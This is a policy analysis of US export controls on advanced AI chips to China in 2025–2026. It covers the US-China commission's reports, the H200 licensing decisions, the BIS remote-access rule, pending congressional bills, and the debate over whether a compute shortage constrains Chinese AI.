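The commission also wanted BIS to move every item under a presumption of denial for China, or for a Chinese organisation, to the stricter policy of denial. Exporters could no longer argue that a particular sale is harmless, and BIS would lose much of the discretion it had used for Huawei. But the proposal covers only items already under the presumption, so it would not have stopped sales to SMIC of tools that also work on older production lines. BIS could also exempt an item by giving it a looser standard, as it did with the H200 two months after the report.

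The commission proposed an intelligence unit inside BIS, with analysts from the intelligence agencies, to find diverted goods. The unit would combine technical knowledge of chips with financial records and other intelligence, and report to Congress on what more it needed to anticipate evasion. End-use checks can establish whether a server is where it should be, but they are much less useful than bank records for discovering that apparently unrelated buyers share an owner.

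The commission also wanted BIS to reward private citizens who report violations, on the model of a Treasury programme. That programme pays between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects in penalties above $1 million, so information that led to a $100 million penalty could earn $10 million to $30 million. Rewards are well suited to exposing diversion, because employees of resellers, freight companies and data centres often know things that no inspector will see. They work best against large companies with assets in the United States, since a shell company in Asia may close before the government can collect a penalty.

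Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* lists several smaller measures. For certain goods that Russia seeks, sellers would have to check more carefully before shipping to China or Hong Kong. BIS would also get more people and technology to enforce controls related to Hong Kong.

One recommendation in the manufacturing chapter is classified. The public list gives only its subject, competition between the United States and China in advanced technology, so it may or may not concern chips.

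### A single agency for controls and sanctions

In its first and most ambitious recommendation, the commission asked Congress to consider combining BIS with at least three other offices: the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which runs financial sanctions; the State Department's Office of Export Control Cooperation; and the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration. The new agency would be part of the intelligence community and have enforcement powers comparable to the Treasury's. Its head would report to one cabinet member or to the President, "unencumbered by the interagency processes".

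The commission argues that no agency now has clear responsibility for stopping evasion. One office may track the money and another the goods, so neither has the whole case. This is plausible, since smugglers do move both. But the commission left Congress to decide where in the government to put the new agency, and conceded that creating it would probably take several years. It proposed the changes at BIS partly to improve enforcement in the meantime.

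Removing the interagency process also has a drawback, because that process forces Commerce to hear objections from the Pentagon and the State Department. An agency that answers to one person can tighten or loosen controls faster. The largest changes in chip policy in 2025 and 2026 were the Trump administration's decisions to permit sales. Those decisions did not result from responsibility being split among agencies, and a merged agency would presumably have carried them out too.

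### The H20, the H200 and the argument about dependence

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which effectively banned the chip there. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. The commission, whose text covers events up to 10 October 2025, complains that American chip bans had become "bargaining chips" in the trade talks. China also had leverage in those talks, because it dominates rare earth processing and had restricted rare earth exports.

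A bigger change came after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late 2025. Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case. The H200 has the same arithmetic capacity as the H100, so its score is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had banned nine months earlier.

The January rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and it capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The policy was nearly the opposite of the commission's, because it replaced a presumption of denial with individual review and allowed the hardware to be sold outright.

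Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had long argued for selling chips to China. In April 2026 he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The broader argument is that Chinese companies which build on American chips will stay dependent on them, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Export controls probably do strengthen Beijing's wish for independence, and the commission's manufacturing chapter lists them as one reason that self-reliance became Beijing's top technology priority. The argument gets some further support from a footnote in that chapter, which cites John David Minnich of the London School of Economics. He argues that China refrained from forcing leading chip companies to hand over technology in the 2000s and 2010s because its export factories needed their products.

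The main reply is in the same chapter, which cites the political scientist Mark Dallas. He traces China's push for self-reliance to 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance and eight years before the first chip rule. The chapter also describes how foreign companies that supplied China with high-speed trains transferred their technology in return for market access, and so helped create their leading competitor. If Beijing intends to replace Nvidia anyway, selling chips to China may delay this, but Chinese laboratories will have the computing power in the meantime. Renting out the chips would preserve some of the dependence Huang wanted without handing them over, unless China's government refuses to let its companies rely on American clouds.

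The H200 sales did not last long enough to settle the matter. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible, and that both governments were scrutinising the trade. Deliveries then rose sharply, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products and had left them out of its forecast. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

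By late 2026, American chips that BIS was willing to license were not reaching China, though neither the commission's proposals nor a change in the licence standard had stopped them. Chinese buyers had seen supplies of American chips stop, resume and stop again within 20 months, which is a poor basis for lasting dependence, whatever the merits of Huang's argument.

### What Congress has done

Congress had passed none of these measures by 4 December 2026, but it was close. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July to put three export control bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Beijing objected that the measures would disrupt global supply chains.

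On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach them to the defence bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips of the Blackwell class, one generation newer than the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. For those chips, this is stricter than a policy of denial because BIS would have no application to consider. But the ban is temporary, and it leaves the H200 under case-by-case review. The Chip Security Act is closer to what the commission asked for, provided the final text requires a signal from the chip and not just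 a company's word. None of the three bills includes the merger of BIS with the sanctions office.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so an export control measure is much more likely to pass as part of one than alone. Negotiators can still remove the measure from the final text, as they did in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act. The Senate had included the Act in its version of the bill, and it would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips.

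## The 2026 report: China's compute shortage, remote access and US supply

The commission published its next annual report on 18 November 2026, two days after BIS released a rule on renting chips and one day after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping chips to China. The AI chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, from the silicon wafers that chips are made on to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The commission labelled the chapter Part One.

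The commission had discussed the same subjects in public on 4 June, in two roundtables led by commissioners Leland Miller and Chris Slevin. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), one covered China's progress in making its own chipmaking equipment and data centres, and the other covered how both countries were trying to innovate at the cutting edge.

### Where China falls short

The 2026 report's central finding is that China's shortage of compute is "substantial" and "largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). In 2024, the commission listed compute as one of several ingredients of AI.

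The commission named four weak points. Chinese factories lag in making the most advanced processors, partly because they have never been able to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. China makes almost no HBM because ChangXin, its main memory manufacturer, does not yet mass-produce it. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC still trail foreign suppliers in most of the machines a leading factory needs. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a laboratory that switches to Huawei's processors has to rewrite and retune a lot of code.

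"Largely due" is fair for imports, since Chinese customers bought the H200 in quantity once BIS licensed it and would presumably have bought more without a licence requirement. It explains the rest less completely. China's chip factories were behind Taiwan's well before 2022, and Beijing was scrutinising purchases of the H200 in 2026. CUDA's advantage comes from nearly 20 years of use rather than from export rules. Controls may even weaken that advantage, because Chinese programmers who can't get Nvidia chips have to learn to write for Huawei's.

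### What the Chinese military tried to buy

The commission also found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was seeking Nvidia chips for "intelligentised warfare", its term for putting AI into weapons, command and logistics. Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan processors still trail those of the American companies Nvidia and AMD, according to *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

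The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, combining the commission's report with Reuters reporting, describes procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which PLA-linked units repeatedly sought A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips. The stated uses included cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development.

The requests do not show that any chips were delivered, and for part of that period Nvidia could sell some of these chips in China without a chip licence. The H200 requests are more significant because anyone who supplied that chip to China before January 2026, when BIS made such sales possible, was probably breaking the rules.

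Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported that a university with deep ties to the PLA had bought H200s in October 2026. Newtalk identifies it as Northwestern Polytechnical University and says it also rented computing power. Licensed H200s were reaching China in quantity by then, so a Chinese reseller could have supplied the university without smuggling chips into the country. The sale would still have needed a US licence.

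The same Reuters reporting found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence as a whole suggests that the Chinese military prefers Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and can get at least some of them. A commercial laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but a weapons institute may need only a few hundred to run simulations. Controls that leave China's AI companies badly short of chips could therefore constrain the military much less, even though BIS was most concerned about the military when it wrote them.

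### A certificate about American supply

The commission made 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities. According to Radio Free Asia, it proposed amending ECRA to require anyone exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sale did not displace manufacturing and AI capacity needed in the United States. The certification would cover advanced wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory.

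Nvidia's chips for China and for America compete for some of the same parts. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM and a B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, carries eight, so the memory for four H200s would supply three B200s:

4 × 6 = 3 × 8 = 24 stacks.

On BIS's measure of processing power, the three B200s score about 108,000 together and the four H200s about 63,000. If memory is the scarce part, shipping the older chip to China takes more computing power from American buyers than it gives China. This is true only if Nvidia could have used the memory in a B200, so it doesn't apply to H200s already in a warehouse, or when packaging lines, rather than memory, limit production.

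Congress had already considered putting American buyers first in the GAIN AI Act of 2025, but that bill dealt with finished chips. The commission's test applies further up the supply chain. A company could fill every American order for the current H200 and still use up memory needed for future chips.

BIS had also adopted a similar requirement in the January 2026 rule that allowed H200 sales. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that the rule covers chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800, while the B200 exceeds both limits. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers. The commission's proposal would put that idea into law, so BIS could not drop it, and would explicitly name memory and packaging.

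The AI OVERWATCH Act has a related condition. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* reports that a witness named Alperovitch recommended the bill at a House hearing because it would require notice to Congress before an export and assurances that the sale did not come at America's expense. Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding chip licensing provisions to ECRA directly after section 1758, which covers emerging and foundational technologies and which the commission's staff complained about in 2021. The commission's certificate could easily be added alongside those provisions.

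Enforcing it would be harder. Nvidia can promise to serve American customers first, but TSMC in Taiwan and the Korean memory companies decide how to divide their own output. An honest exporter could sign for nearly any order when their factories have spare capacity, but could hardly sign when they are fully booked, because almost any order for China would then use capacity that might have gone to an American order. The certificate's strictness would depend on the market rather than on how dangerous the chip is, so it can't replace a security review. It also assumes that some sales to China will continue, which is far from the policy of denial that the commission wanted in 2025.

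### How the remote access rule works

The commission found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely in places such as Malaysia. BIS had already acted by the day the commission published, filing an interim final rule on 16 November that took effect on 19 November. Work on the controls had begun much earlier. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a reduced version of the AI diffusion rule and reported that officials were expected to share it with industry as early as September. The Biden administration had issued the original diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, and the next administration abandoned it.

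BIS regulates the rental of compute by requiring licences for the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an advanced AI chip needs a licence if it is for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Beijing company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

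The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the transaction.

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 5,000 processors and plans to rent 4,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI laboratory. Before November, it could generally have bought and rented out the processors without a licence. Now the order needs a licence both because the processors are going to Malaysia and because of who will rent them. If an American cloud company bought the same processors for its own data centre in Malaysia, the exemption could remove the requirement based on destination but not the one based on the customer.

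BIS's regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer may need a licence even for chips it has already installed. How much the rule blocks will depend on how "significant" is defined. A laboratory might stay below the limit by splitting its work among several providers, although training a single large model that way is slow and awkward. A start-up that moved its headquarters and parent company out of China would also fall outside the ownership test.

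Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the restrictions target third-party data centres abroad. Renting a chip in Virginia to a Chinese customer presents a different legal problem, because the chip never leaves the US and so has not been exported.

Another part of the rule concerns chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip, and BIS left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This directly affects China's compute, because a good Chinese design is worth much more if a Taiwanese foundry makes it.

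John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had exploited the loophole "for years".

### Renting under supervision, or not at all

As Morrison Foerster describes it, the rule matches only half of the rental model that the commission proposed in 2025. BIS has created the licence requirement that the model needed, at least for data centres abroad, but not the standing exception for supervised rentals.

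Under the rental model, the danger is losing control of the hardware, so a Chinese company may train a commercial model on a supervised American cloud. The November rule instead withholds the computing power itself, whoever owns the chip. This fits the commission's 2026 finding better, because if a shortage of compute is holding China back, renting it out relieves the shortage just as well as selling it. BIS could still approve supervised rentals one at a time, or write the exception later.

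Congress could give the rule a firmer legal basis by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS control remote use of a chip directly. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It was not among the three export control bills proposed for the annual defence bill, so the November rule may have to operate without it for some time. A later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one issued it. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) want legislators to use the scandal over Jensen Huang's departure to close the remaining loopholes themselves. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, which reviews the bills, lists a possible loss of foreign market share among the costs.

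The MATCH Act, the equipment bill among those three, would address the problem of older production lines that the commission described in 2023. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, apparently drawn from the bill, calls for controls on equipment going to any "key" chip factory, with a presumption of denial. A Chinese buyer would gain little by saying that a machine was for 28-nanometre chips, because the controls would depend on the factory, not the machine's stated purpose.

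The amendment would also require licences for servicing equipment already installed. Lithography and etching machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing can reduce the output of machines that China stockpiled years ago. The amendment calls for allied suppliers to adopt the same controls and for a report to Congress within 120 days on how the diplomacy is going. If the Netherlands and Japan did not adopt the controls, Chinese orders would move to US allies, as they did in 2023.

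### Does a shortage of compute hold China back?

Some of the best evidence that it does comes from China. On 6 December Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave his new model M4 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. Chi and Xu (2026) reported this in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with no interest in making American export controls look effective. Yan may have wanted an excuse for a middling model, but other companies also act as if they are short of compute. War on the Rocks reports that DeepSeek, which long avoided outside capital, has been favouring state-backed investors who can give it access to computing infrastructure. It attributes this more to scarcity of compute than to loyalty to the government.

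The stakes may also be rising because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from a research firm that studies China's economy, puts this process at the center of the current argument over export controls. If a laboratory can turn computing power into research by running thousands of AI researchers at once, a country with more chips also improves its models faster, and a modest lead can grow. On this view, 2026 is the worst possible time to relax the controls. David Feith, a former White House official, told a Senate committee in June that the United States faced a "historic opportunity", and he wanted strong export controls to protect it (Feith (2026)).

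One problem with this case is that a shortage of chips pushes engineers to use them more efficiently. Yan said that his engineers had made M4 55 times more efficient in two months, partly by having the model use only about 0.2 per cent of its data in each calculation. Whether such gains defeat the controls depends on what the compute is for. If a Chinese laboratory has 10,000 chips and an American one has 100,000, a 55-fold gain gives the Chinese laboratory the equivalent of 550,000 chips, enough for many jobs that it could not do before. But if the American laboratory adopts the same methods, it has the equivalent of 5.5 million and is still ten times ahead. That ratio matters in a race for the best model, but running a warehouse or inspecting welds takes only a fixed amount of compute, so each gain in efficiency makes the controls matter less for those uses.

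The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), published in March, makes this second point about factories. Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download, adapt and run, and which need less compute to deploy. Manufacturers use these models in their factories, which produces data that nobody outside the factory has, and the data help improve the next system. The paper finds that this process depends less and less on the best hardware. Even if the United States succeeds in limiting China's training compute, China could still gain an edge in AI "rooted in its physical economy".

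That does not contradict the annual report's finding of a shortage, because China can be short of compute for training the best models and still have enough for its factories. But it does weaken the broader claim that compute decides the competition, especially if the two countries want different things from AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are aiming at practical uses rather than artificial general intelligence (Chan (2026)). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* makes a similar criticism of American strategy, accusing it of "AI stack myopia", a fixation on whatever explains America's lead today.

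*Two Loops* also has a weakness. A small model that spots scratches on a car door needs little compute, but a model that plans production for a whole plant or controls hundreds of robots all day may need a great deal. If industrial AI moves toward such models, factories will face the same shortage as the laboratories.

Chinese models also perform better than China's chip supply would suggest. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on 20 November, found that they come close to the leading American models and that much of their apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from those models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. This partly restores the compute argument, since a good Chinese model may indirectly reflect American computing power. But distillation also offers a way around the chip shortage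 that export controls on chips don't close, because copying a capability takes far less compute than developing it first and doesn't require importing or renting Nvidia processors.

A March 2026 CSIS paper, which its co-author Charles Wessner cites in his congressional testimony (Wessner), argues that allied export controls have strengthened China's drive to make its own semiconductors. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reports that by June a growing number of Chinese laboratories were experimenting with moving the early phases of training onto domestic chips. They would have had less reason to try this if Nvidia's chips had been freely available.

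Four years after the first rule, though, China still lacked mass-produced HBM and trailed in most advanced equipment, and Yan was still complaining about his supply. The drawback CSIS describes, a stronger Chinese chip industry, probably lies mostly in the future, while the shortage is already here. Whether delaying China is worth that drawback depends a good deal on timing. It is worth it if the next few years of AI research matter more than the following ten, but it may not be if the gains from AI come slowly, through factories.
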